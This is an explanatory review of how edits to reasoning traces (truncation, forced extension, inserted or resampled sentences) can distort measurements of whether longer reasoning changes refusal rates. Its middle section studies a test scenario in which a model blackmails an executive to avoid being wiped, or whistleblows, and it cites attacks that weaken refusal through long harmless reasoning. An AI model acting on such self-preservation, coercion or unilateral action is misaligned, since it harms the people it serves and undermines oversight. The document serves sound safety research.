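# Validity threats in experiments that edit, cut or extend a model's reasoning

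## What these experiments change and what they try to measure

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning improves results in mathematics and programming, and researchers have asked whether it also improves safety, in particular whether a model that reasons for longer refuses more harmful requests. Some experiments test this by cutting the reasoning short, forcing the model to continue it or changing its wording, and then counting refusals. However, these changes can affect the number of refusals for reasons unrelated to the length of the reasoning.

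### From prompt to answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each one from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, enclosed in special markers, and then a final answer that depends on both the prompt and the trace. A rollout is one complete sampled run from a given starting text. Because sampling is random, two rollouts from the same prompt can end differently, for example one in a refusal and the other in compliance.

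Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much of that variation depends on the trace. They took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had four open models write five traces for each, and drew five answers from every trace. An automated grader scored each answer for compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied less within one trace than across all five, which would not happen if the trace made no difference. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the standard deviation fell to 0.003 when the trace was fixed, though that model refuses most of the prompts anyway, so its scores varied little to begin with. Much of the decision therefore depends on the trace, which makes the trace a sensible thing to experiment on.

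Papers disagree about how longer reasoning traces affect safety. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (January 2025) reported that many attacks on OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, succeeded less often when the models used more computation for reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) claims the opposite, that long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue that the outcome is mostly settled early in the trace, so later reasoning seldom changes it.

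### Why sorting natural traces by length does not settle it

The cheapest test would be to collect a few thousand rollouts, sort them by the length of the trace and compare refusal rates. The trouble is that requests differ. A flagrantly harmful request probably gets a short trace and a refusal. A borderline one gets more weighing up, hence a longer trace, and more often ends in compliance. Here is an invented case with 1,000 requests of each kind, in which length has no effect whatever:

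| Requests | Short traces | Refused | Long traces | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrant | 900 | 855 (95%) | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Borderline | 200 | 110 (55%) | 800 | 440 (55%) |
| All | 1,100 | 965 (88%) | 900 | 535 (59%) |

Within each kind of request, the refusal rate is the same for short and long traces. When the kinds are pooled, long traces appear to lower the refusal rate by 29 percentage points, because the difficulty of the request is a confounder that affects both trace length and refusal.

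The same pattern appears in real results from mathematics. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. Difficulty could contribute to this gap, because hard problems get both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that harder questions do get longer reasoning, but that shorter attempts at the same question are still more often right. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the raw correlation. Both results concern right and wrong answers, so it is only a reasonable guess that refusals follow the same pattern.

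One remedy is to compare traces only with other traces for the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses 16 traces per question, subtracts the question's average length and average correctness from each trace's values, and correlates the remainders. The same method would work for refusals. It controls for the question's difficulty, but other confounders remain because the lengths were not assigned experimentally. For example, a trace that goes back and forth is longer than one that doesn't, and the back and forth may be what changes the answer, rather than the length.

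Zaremba's group found an example of this. On many tasks, attacks succeeded less often when the group asked the models for more reasoning effort. But within every effort level except the lowest, the 5% of runs that used the most computation did worse than the median run. So greater assigned length (what the experimenter asked for) went with better results, while the greatest realized lengths (what the model actually produced) went with worse ones. Zaremba and colleagues read the very long runs as unproductive loops. The inputs that send a model into a long loop may also be harder to withstand, which would be the confounder again.

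### The basic interventions

If natural lengths mislead, experimenters can set the length themselves. An intervention is a deliberate change to a trace, after which the model continues or answers. Most of these experiments use one of five kinds of intervention.

Suppose a user has lost the key to her garden shed and asks how to get the padlock off. The model's trace has four sentences: "The user wants to remove a padlock. Removing someone else's padlock could be burglary. She says the shed is her own. I can explain how to use bolt cutters." In its answer, the model explains how to use bolt cutters.

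- Truncate: the experimenter keeps the first two sentences, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and lets the model answer. The remark about burglary is now the last thing before the answer.
- Extend: the model is about to end its trace after the bolt cutters. The experimenter withholds the end marker, adds "Wait," and the model writes on, perhaps about whether she can prove that the shed is hers.
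- Insert: the experimenter slips in "Locksmiths usually ask for proof of ownership" after the burglary sentence, and the model continues from there.
- Replace: "She says the shed is her own" becomes "She does not say whose shed it is."
- Resample: the experimenter throws away everything after the burglary sentence and has the model write the rest again, say ten times, to see how often it ends in a refusal.

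Inserting, replacing and extending all rely on a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Resampling needs no outside text, because the model wrote the part that is kept.

Two of these tests, truncation and the inserted mistake, go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied faithfulness, or whether the written reasoning is really what leads to the answer. The researchers prompted an ordinary 175-billion-parameter assistant to think step by step on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its traces averaged four sentences, which is tiny by today's standards. For truncation, the researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. For the mistake test, they had a second model write a wrong version of one sentence, replaced the original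 with it, and let the first model carry on from the error. If the final answer stays the same despite these changes, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning.

The results varied widely by task. Truncation changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a later study in the same line, attributes nearly all of this variation to difficulty. Across 28,584 continuations, how hard the task was for the model accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the study's statistical analysis could explain, and the type of edit accounted for 0.8%. On easy tasks, models reached the right answer despite the damaged reasoning, but on hard tasks they followed it to a wrong answer.

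When experimenters set the trace length by hand, difficulty no longer determines which requests get long traces, but it can still determine how much an edit changes the response. If the pattern carries over to refusals, a test set full of flagrant requests will show almost no effect from any intervention, and that result will be due to the choice of requests.

Models respond strongly when the edit concerns something the request leaves open. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models normally included an expected element in over 99% of their answers. After the experimenters inserted a hint into the trace, that share fell by 73 to 92 percentage points.

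### What "the effect of length" refers to

Let $Y$ be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $L$ be the number of tokens in the trace. The experiments are after

$$E[Y \mid do(L = l)],$$

the refusal rate that would result if someone set the length to $l$ for every request. The "do" is standard notation in causal inference and marks the difference from $E[Y \mid L = l]$, the refusal rate among rollouts that merely happened to have length $l$. In the table above, $E[Y \mid L = l]$ is 88% for short traces and 59% for long ones. $E[Y \mid do(L = l)]$ is 75% for both, the plain average of 95% and 55%.

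But nobody can set $L$ directly. Length is a property of a text, and to get a trace of $l$ tokens the experimenter needs some procedure $m$ that produces an actual text $t$ of that length. Write $q_m(t \mid x, l)$ for the probability that the procedure yields text $t$ for request $x$. What an experiment estimates is then

$$E[Y \mid do(L = l),\, m] = E_x \sum_{t:\,|t| = l} q_m(t \mid x, l)\; P(Y = 1 \mid x, t).$$

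The last factor, the chance of a refusal given the request and the trace, belongs to the model. The factor $q_m$ belongs to the experimenter. Change the procedure and the result can change, with the same model, the same requests and the same $l$. Leave the procedure out and the expression has no definite value. (Epidemiologists have similar trouble with "the effect of losing ten kilos", which depends on whether one loses them by exercise or by illness.)

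In the padlock case, truncation leaves a two-sentence trace that ends on burglary. Another two-sentence trace might read: "She has lost the key to her own shed. I can explain how to use bolt cutters." The two traces are about the same length but would probably lead to opposite answers.

Real models behave this way too, at least on some prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues took one harmful prompt whose outcome varied from trace to trace and started an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning with different opening sentences. One began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime; over 15 rollouts the average compliance score was 0.98. Another, a word shorter, began with "someone is asking me how to" commit it, and the score was 0.00. They picked the prompt from a set where the trace clearly decides the outcome, so this is an extreme case. Still, the two openings were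 almost the same length, so when an experimenter pads or trims a trace, the choice of text could change the outcome a lot even if the length hardly changes.

Lanham and colleagues tested the effect of length without content by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots. Accuracy on AQuA rose from 28% to 43% with real reasoning but did not rise with dots at any length. Two experiments on the same model can therefore find different effects of "longer reasoning" on accuracy, each correct for the procedure it used.

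Two papers that disagree about how reasoning length affects safety also control length differently. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses budget forcing, which adds the end marker and the words "Final Answer:" once a trace reaches its token budget, and adds "Wait," if the model tries to stop sooner. From 100 to 16,000 tokens, the refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed; for Qwen3-8B it stayed near 70%. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) caps the reasoning of three DeepSeek models at 1,024 tokens and then at progressively lower limits. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, fell almost steadily as the cap was lowered. The paper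 calls this a positive correlation between length and robustness, but its data show a negative one. With reasoning switched off, the smallest model's attack success rate was 3.1%, compared with 70.9% with reasoning on.

So one group finds that safety changes little with reasoning length, and the other finds that shorter reasoning is safer. They disagree partly because they tested different ranges of length. On a second benchmark, WildJailbreak, Chen and colleagues also saw little change between 1,024 and 32 tokens, and the big drop came only when almost no reasoning was left. The requests differ as well. But capping reasoning at ten tokens is a different kind of intervention from prompting the model repeatedly with "Wait," until it fills a budget of 16,000, so it would be a mistake to draw a single curve through the results. Zaremba's group set length in another way, by asking for more effort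 and leaving the text to the model. Even they found little benefit on misuse prompts where it is debatable what counts as a violation. A newer study, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), also raised the reasoning effort but found more refusals, particularly in long contexts where the model has to piece the harmful aim together from fragments.

$Y$ needs the same care as $L$. Wu and colleagues found that robustness stayed flat as the budget grew when they judged the final answer, but fell by 20% to 40% when they judged the trace itself for harmful content. They point out that a longer text is more likely to contain something harmful, so some decline is almost guaranteed.

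### False effects and hidden effects

An artifact is a difference in results that comes from the method rather than the thing under study. It can create a false effect or hide a real one. Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests whether its trace has 200 tokens or 2,000, but cutting the trace off at 200 tokens raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The experimenter records 80% for short traces and 70% for long ones, and wrongly concludes that long reasoning weakens refusal. Now suppose longer reasoning does increase refusal, from a true rate of 70% at 200 tokens to 80% at 2,000. The same artifact raises the short condition to 80%, so the experimenter sees no difference and concludes that length has no effect.

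In general the observed difference equals the true difference plus the artifact at the long length minus the artifact at the short length. An artifact of equal size at every length cancels out and does no harm to the comparison. The dangerous ones grow or shrink with length, and most of the known threats can:

- Inserted text may be off-policy, that is, text the model would not plausibly have written at that point, and the model may ignore it or repair it.
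- Cutting a trace off, or forcing it past its natural end, may change the answer through the interruption itself.
- The model may notice that someone altered its reasoning and answer differently for that reason.
- With few rollouts, chance alone can produce a gap of several points or bury a real one.
- An automated grader may mislabel long outputs more often than short ones.

### Why most of the evidence comes from open-weight models

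To edit a trace, a researcher puts text between the reasoning markers and has the model continue from it. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the researcher controls the whole sequence of tokens. With a closed model, the provider controls the sequence. Wu and colleagues, writing in July 2025, described hiding the reasoning as common practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and named xAI's Grok as a commercial service that showed it. Providers often revise their interfaces, so that list may soon be out of date. A service that shows a trace also does not necessarily let researchers change it.

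A closed model may still offer a setting for reasoning effort, the kind of control that Zaremba's group, working inside OpenAI, used on o1-preview and o1-mini. This setting changes the assigned length and leaves the wording to the model, so it adds no foreign text, but experimenters can't control what the extra tokens contain.

The editing studies used fairly small models. The budget-forcing results cover models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model Ri and colleagues tested has about 20 billion, and they list the restriction to moderate sizes as a limitation. Lanham's group had found that larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks. If that also holds for refusals, an edit that flips the answer of an 8-billion-parameter model could have much less effect on the far larger systems that most people use.

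## Edits the model would not have written itself

Experimenters often change the length or content of a reasoning trace by inserting a sentence they wrote. The model then has to continue from text it would probably never have produced. It may ignore the inserted sentence, argue against it or return to its earlier plan, and each of these reactions can change both the answer and the length of the trace.

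### On-policy and off-policy edits

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the trace up to that point, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from a different context are usually off-policy.

Whether a sentence is on-policy depends on where it appears. In the padlock example, "She says the shed is her own" is on-policy after the remark about burglary because the model wrote it there. The same sentence would be off-policy in a trace about the padlock on a neighbour's gate, even though the model once wrote it.

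To make an on-policy edit, the experimenter has the model write the next sentence many times from the chosen point and keeps the versions with the intended meaning. This takes far more computation than typing a sentence, so it matters whether the two methods give different results.

### Handwritten sentences compared with resampled ones

Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had devised. The model plays an email assistant at a consulting firm. From the inbox it learns that the firm will wipe it at five o'clock, that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Some runs end with the model blackmailing him. In a second scenario the outcome of interest is whistleblowing, in which the model takes someone's misconduct to a higher authority or to another person it affects. The comparison went as follows:

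1. In each trace, the researchers picked the five sentence positions that had the most influence on the outcome. (Random positions later gave similar results.)
2. At each position they inserted a sentence that might deter the model. It raised an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern or a question, or it called for a pause.
3. The sentence came from one of four sources. The researchers wrote it by hand, took it from another model's traces, took it from the same model's traces in other runs, or sampled it from the model at that exact point.
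4. To find resampled sentences with the right meaning, they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence means, and kept the close matches.
5. The model continued from the inserted sentence, and the researchers compared how often it then resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing.

Sentences from the three off-policy sources changed these rates very little. Resampled sentences changed them much more, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The same model also wrote the sentences in one of the off-policy sources, so these share a style with the resampled sentences and differ mainly in that the model did not write them at this point in this trace. An unfamiliar style therefore can't be the whole reason off-policy text has so little effect.

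The researchers also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see how the model immediately responded. It could continue as before (no effect), refer to the inserted sentence without changing course (acknowledgment), or change direction (plan shift).

| Scenario and reaction | Handwritten | From another model | Same model, other run | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
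| Blackmail: acknowledgment | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledgment | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences 24.5% to 27.6% of the time and resampled ones 11.4% of the time. But its plan shifted at similar rates, 62.0% to 64.7% for off-policy sentences and 67.4% for resampled ones. It is odd that only one kind of sentence changes the outcome when both change the plan so often.

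This may be partly because the model changes direction for a sentence or two and then returns to its earlier plan, outside the window. The "plan shift" label is also very broad. In one of the paper's examples, a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach moved the model from a technical idea to exploiting the executive's affair. That counts as a plan shift, though it hardly makes blackmail less likely. Checking only that the model responded to an inserted sentence therefore does not show that the sentence had its intended effect.

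On mathematics problems the pattern partly reversed, with the model carrying on unaffected after 32.3% of resampled sentences and only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Another possibility is that a resampled sentence in a calculation is often what the model would have written next anyway, so no change is visible. Models therefore don't ignore off-policy text in every domain, and researchers can't assume that it weakens an edit's effect by a fixed amount.

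The group gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write the insertions, an approach similar to handwriting sentences to which the model assigns high probability. These insertions were still weaker than resampled sentences.

In a study of reasoning length, weak insertions would mostly hide effects. Suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 70% to 80% when it deliberates longer on its own. An experimenter instead lengthens the traces with handwritten deliberation, which influences the model in only one trace out of ten. The refusal rate rises only to 71%, and the experimenter concludes that longer reasoning makes no difference.

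### Why a deleted idea can return

Deleting a sentence has a related problem, because the model's reasons for writing it remain. If an experimenter removes "She says the shed is her own" from the padlock trace, the request still mentions the woman's own garden shed, and the model can make the same point two sentences later. The answer stays the same, so the deleted sentence seems not to have mattered.

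Macar and colleagues use a resilience score to measure how persistently a removed idea returns. They remove a sentence, have the model continue from that point, and search the new text for the sentence most similar to the one removed. If the similarity exceeds a threshold (they use the median), they count the idea as having returned, resample from the matching sentence, and search again. The score is the number of rounds in a row in which the idea returns, up to a fixed maximum.

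They also use two measures of how much a sentence matters to the outcome. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence at position $i$ and $T_i$ the sentence that the model writes in its place. The outcome $A$ falls into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Counterfactual importance is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

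where $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence in place, $A'$ is the outcome after resampling, and $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. (With few rollouts, its estimate tends to come out too high.)

This formula only requires the replacement itself to be different. It still counts rollouts in which the idea returns further down, and those dilute the measured effect. The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, leaves them out:

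$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Now no sentence from position $i$ onward may resemble the original.

The researchers applied both measures to four open models, with 20 blackmail traces per model and 100 rollouts per sentence. Counterfactual importance was about the same for every category of sentence, but counterfactual++ importance varied. It was highest for sentences that set out a plan and only about 0.001 to 0.003 for sentences in which the model declares that it must survive. For a choice between two outcomes, with natural logarithms, that is like moving a rate from 50% to between 52% and 54%. The survival sentences were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds. The researchers conclude that these sentences work more like rationalizations than causes of the blackmail,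 though they call this suggestive and not definitive.

Counterfactual++ importance keeps only the rollouts in which the idea never returns. This favors short rollouts, which have fewer chances to bring the idea back, and is a particular problem for research on length. Suppose each new sentence has a 5% chance of reviving the idea. A rollout with 10 more sentences stays free of it 60% of the time, but one with 50 more sentences does so only 8% of the time. The remaining rollouts are then mostly short, and an effect that seems to come from the missing idea may come from something else that short traces have in common. The filter also partly explains the high score for plans, since a trace that never mentions a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail.

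A test that doesn't involve the filter also supports the result on survival sentences. When the group inserted such sentences into traces, the blackmail rate hardly changed, whether the sentences were on-policy or off-policy.

### How models repair a damaged trace

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes three ways a model can react when it continues from an injected error. The model may get the right answer without mentioning the error (silent bypass), correct the error in writing (self-correction) or carry it through to a wrong answer (error propagation).

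Models sometimes repair an edit silently, giving the right answer after wrong reasoning that they never visibly corrected. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether this happens because the model discards the damaged trace and solves the problem afresh in its answer. One test removed the question, so that the model had only the damaged trace, and another prompted the model to refer back to the trace. Silent repair still occurred in both cases, especially in larger models. Even if a trace contains no visible objection to an edit, the model may therefore have corrected it afterwards.

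The largest study of written repair comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They collected 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their open-weight models had solved, so that any later failure would probably be due to the edit. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers cut each correct trace at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven edits:

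- A second model added a correct next step.
- A second model paraphrased the entire trace so far.
- Random characters filled a third of the last step.
- A paragraph from Wikipedia replaced the last step.
- A second model added a wrong step.
- A second model added a false mathematical fact.
- The opening of a reasoning trace on an unrelated topic replaced the last step.

Each model then continued its own edited trace eight times, for about 2.9 million continuations in all. The researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

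Most models recovered from nearly all the edits. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model did worst. On the logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B was still right 99.1% of the time after the fifth, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

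The models often recovered by expressing doubt. A classifier marked which of the 20 sentences after each edit suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant, such as "Wait, no." Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. The share of sentences expressing doubt was 0.153 in undisturbed traces. It jumped immediately after an edit, most of all after noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. In some expressions of doubt the model came close to remarking on the tampering, but in most it just returned to the problem. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer.

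Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on doubt. The rewritten text contained few hedges (a share of 0.068), and the models continued in the same confident style (0.076). Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, even though a separate check on 100 traces per subject found that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases were equivalent to the originals. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could also tell paraphrased traces from original ones with up to 99.6% accuracy. These models handled paraphrased reasoning differently from the original, though experimenters may think of the two as the same.

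When the edit was an unrelated opening placed 10% of the way into the trace, adding "Wait" after it also raised the share of logic problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step or a false fact, the gain was about one point at most. Experimenters also add "Wait" to make a model reason for longer, so they may be giving it a cue to reconsider as well as extra tokens.

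### Foreign errors, the model's own errors and idle steps

Models seem to recover less easily from mistakes they made themselves. *Re²* (2026) cut traces at various points, had models complete them, and compared their accuracy with that of fresh attempts at the same problem. Models lost more accuracy the longer they had followed a wrong path, and they rarely recovered once their early reasoning had gone wrong. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and sampled 16 continuations from each of ten points along every trace. In the traces it shows, continuations from early points often succeeded, but further along the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

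These results may partly reflect a tendency for models to follow their own errors and reject foreign ones, since a model's own error fits the surrounding text and the model has less reason to reject it. But the problems also differ. The seven edits were tested only on problems that every model had solved, whereas the failed AIME attempts come from problems that the model had just got wrong. Since difficulty largely determines whether models follow damaged reasoning, it could account for much of the difference in results. A fair test would put foreign errors and the model's own errors into traces for the same problems.

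An edit can also fail to change the answer because the original step contributed nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in a reasoning step slightly and asked for the answer at once, which left the model no room to repair the damage in writing. They then measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this twice for every step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two changes:

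$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{ATE}_{\text{intact}}| + |\text{ATE}_{\text{altered}}|\big).$$

TTS stands for True-Thinking Score, and ATE stands for average treatment effect, which is the change in confidence. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, a change of at most half a percentage point. For the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B, the share was nearly 30%.

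When replacing a step leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored or repaired the edit, or the original step may never have affected the answer. In a safety experiment, the refusal rate after the edit is the same in either case, so it cannot show which explanation is right. If the model ignored or repaired the edit, its own reasoning on the subject might still be what leads it to refuse, whereas under the second explanation that piece of reasoning does not affect refusal.

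### An edit to the content also changes the length

The continuations in the study of seven edits differed in length as well as accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues removed the text they had inserted before comparing each edited trace with the original, so the length differences reflect only what the models wrote. Averaged over models, a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 218% to 239%, depending on where it was inserted.

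Two models account for much of that average. The inserted paragraph lengthened the traces of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 665% and those of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 625%, while the increase in the other seven models ranged from 53% to 167%, with a mean of about 110%. Inserting a harmless, correct step also lengthened Phi's traces by 404%, which suggests that much of its increase came from resuming from an edited trace rather than from the paragraph. In the other eight models, a correct step changed the length by no more than 14%, so the irrelevant text seems to be responsible for their increases.

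Paraphrasing shortened traces by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models, but lengthened them by more than 200% in the other two, Phi and Llama-Nemotron-8B. Because of these two, traces grew longer on average across the nine models, although the paper's text says only that paraphrasing shortens them.

An edit meant to change the content of a model's reasoning can also change its length. Suppose an experimenter inserts an ethical consideration, and refusals rise from 70% to 76% while the average trace grows from 1,000 to 1,300 tokens. The refusal rate alone can't show whether the increase is due to the ethical content, the extra reasoning or the model's response to an unusual sentence in its trace.

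The same confusion can make length appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose length doesn't affect refusals, but the model refuses 8 percentage points more often when it stops to recheck its reasoning. An experimenter pads traces with an irrelevant paragraph. The model responds with "Wait," rechecks its reasoning and writes 2,100 tokens instead of 1,000. Refusals rise from 70% to 78%, so longer reasoning appears to make the model safer.

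Paraphrasing could also hide a real effect. Suppose the true refusal rate is 62% at 400 tokens and 70% at 1,000, and the experimenter creates the short condition by paraphrasing the opening of each trace. If the paraphrase's more assertive style raises refusals by 8 percentage points, the measured refusal rate is 70% in both conditions and the effect of length disappears.

These refusal rates are invented. The models in the study were solving mathematics, science and logic problems, which have correct answers that a model can recheck. Deciding whether to help with a borderline request is a different sort of task, and a burst of doubt might push the model toward refusal, or toward compliance if it had been about to refuse. The study gives good reason to expect edits to change trace length in refusal experiments, but no basis for predicting whether refusals will rise or fall.

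### When a few words decide the outcome

Inserted text can also have too much influence, as the opening-sentence test by Yamaguchi and colleagues showed for refusals. Besides the two openings that scored 0.98 and 0.00 for compliance, they tried three more with nearly the same meaning, all from the first model's own traces. They also repeated the test with a second model. Both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they had learned to imitate that larger model's text.

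| Words in the opening | Mean compliance, first model (8B) | Mean compliance, second model (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 17 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 23 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

If an experimenter compared the 17-word opening with the 23-word one, six extra words would appear to cut the compliance score from 0.98 to 0.07. With the 16-word and 18-word openings, two extra words would appear to raise it from 0.00 to 0.87. Both gaps are far larger than chance would produce in 15 rollouts, but length causes neither. The score seems to depend on whether the model describes someone else as asking the question or treats it as a puzzle of its own. The 22-word opening is an exception, because it is phrased as the model's own puzzle but mostly led to refusal in the first model.

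The second model's results also qualify the finding that sentences from other models have little effect, because openings from the first model affected it strongly. The two models share a teacher, so the openings may have been almost as natural for the second as for the first. Position also matters, since at the start of a trace the model has no plan to return to. It is therefore better to judge a sentence by how well it fits the model and its place in the trace than by its source.

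It is less clear how often a few words have so much influence. The request was an extreme case, and in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome developed more gradually during the reasoning. Ri and colleagues found that the model's internal state at the first reasoning token already predicts fairly well whether it will refuse, which suggests that for many requests the prompt largely determines the outcome before the model writes an opening sentence. Small differences in wording are therefore the greatest threat to validity on borderline requests, which are also the ones researchers need to detect any effect of reasoning.

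### The limits of resampling

Since off-policy text can be too weak and small changes of wording too strong, it is natural to let the model write the edits itself. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the trace so far and $M$ the set of sentences with the wanted meaning. With resampled edits, the experimenter measures

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x, c, M) = \sum_{t \in M} \frac{p(t \mid x, c)}{p(M \mid x, c)}\; P(Y = 1 \mid x, c, t),$$

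where $Y = 1$ means refusal, as before. This is the average refusal rate over all the ways the model might express that meaning at that point, with the likelier wordings counting for more. A handwritten edit replaces the whole average with one sentence of the experimenter's choosing. If that sentence happens to be one of the decisive wordings, the result will be extreme and will say little about the meaning in general.

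The average still includes the effects of everything else the sentences in $M$ contain. Suppose the experimenter wants to add doubt to the padlock trace and keeps the sampled sentence "But I can't be sure the shed is hers, so I should suggest a locksmith." This sentence contains a decision to suggest a locksmith as well as doubt. If the model then declines to explain the bolt cutters, the decision may be the reason. A filter based on similar meaning can easily let such sentences through. The examples in *Thought Branches* may have the same problem. The off-policy expressions of doubt are general remarks, along the lines of "But I'm not sure," while a resampled one dismisses the particular idea in the preceding sentence as speculative. Some of the extra effect of resampled text may come from this more specific content rather than from being on-policy.

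Some thoughts are also too rare to collect by sampling. If a model expresses a thought once in 1,000 attempts, an experimenter needs about 20,000 samples to collect 20 examples, and then more rollouts to measure their effect. A model that firmly refuses a request may never write a sentence that favors helping. The experimenter then has to drop that request or that position in the reasoning, so the study covers only cases in which the model was already undecided.

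To study length with on-policy text, an experimenter can resample the rest of a trace many times and compare the long continuations with the short ones. But the experimenter still doesn't set the lengths, so back-and-forth reasoning remains a confounder, as it does when researchers compare whole traces for the same question.

Handwritten edits are still the right method for studying how a model handles text it did not write. An attacker who can write into a model's reasoning will not use only sentences the model might have produced, and a search tool may return an irrelevant page in the middle of a trace. In such cases, the experiment studies the model's tendency to ignore, dispute or repair the text. Writing edits by hand also lets the experimenter insert exactly the same words in every trace, which resampling cannot do.

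## Cutting reasoning short or forcing it to continue

Truncation avoids the main problem with handwritten sentences, because every word before the cut is the model's own. The experimenter adds only a marker that ends the reasoning and perhaps a few words to prompt an answer. Forced extension may add only one word. But these additions come just before the answer or the extra reasoning, so they can affect the result, as can the change in length.

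### What happens at a cut

Truncation experiments may cut a trace after a certain number of tokens, at a fraction of its natural length or at the end of a sentence. Some experimenters also add an answer cue, such as "Final Answer:", after the end marker.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1* as a simple way to shorten or lengthen a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning about mathematics and science questions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues later applied it to harmful requests, using the same answer cue.

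Models can usually answer when someone closes their reasoning early. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that their model did so even before they trained it on unfinished traces. Other ways of stopping a model are less reliable. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Guojun Wu (2025) tried to stop four models by adding a hint or an instruction to the end of their text, but they kept reasoning. A new system prompt that demanded the answer "without any explanation or reasoning" worked for three of them. The fourth, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, kept reasoning, so Wu left it out of the truncation tests.

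Cutting the padlock trace after the burglary sentence leaves a concern unresolved and removes the conclusion, so the model has to reach one while writing the answer. The cut also makes the end marker off-policy, because the model would hardly ever have stopped after that sentence.

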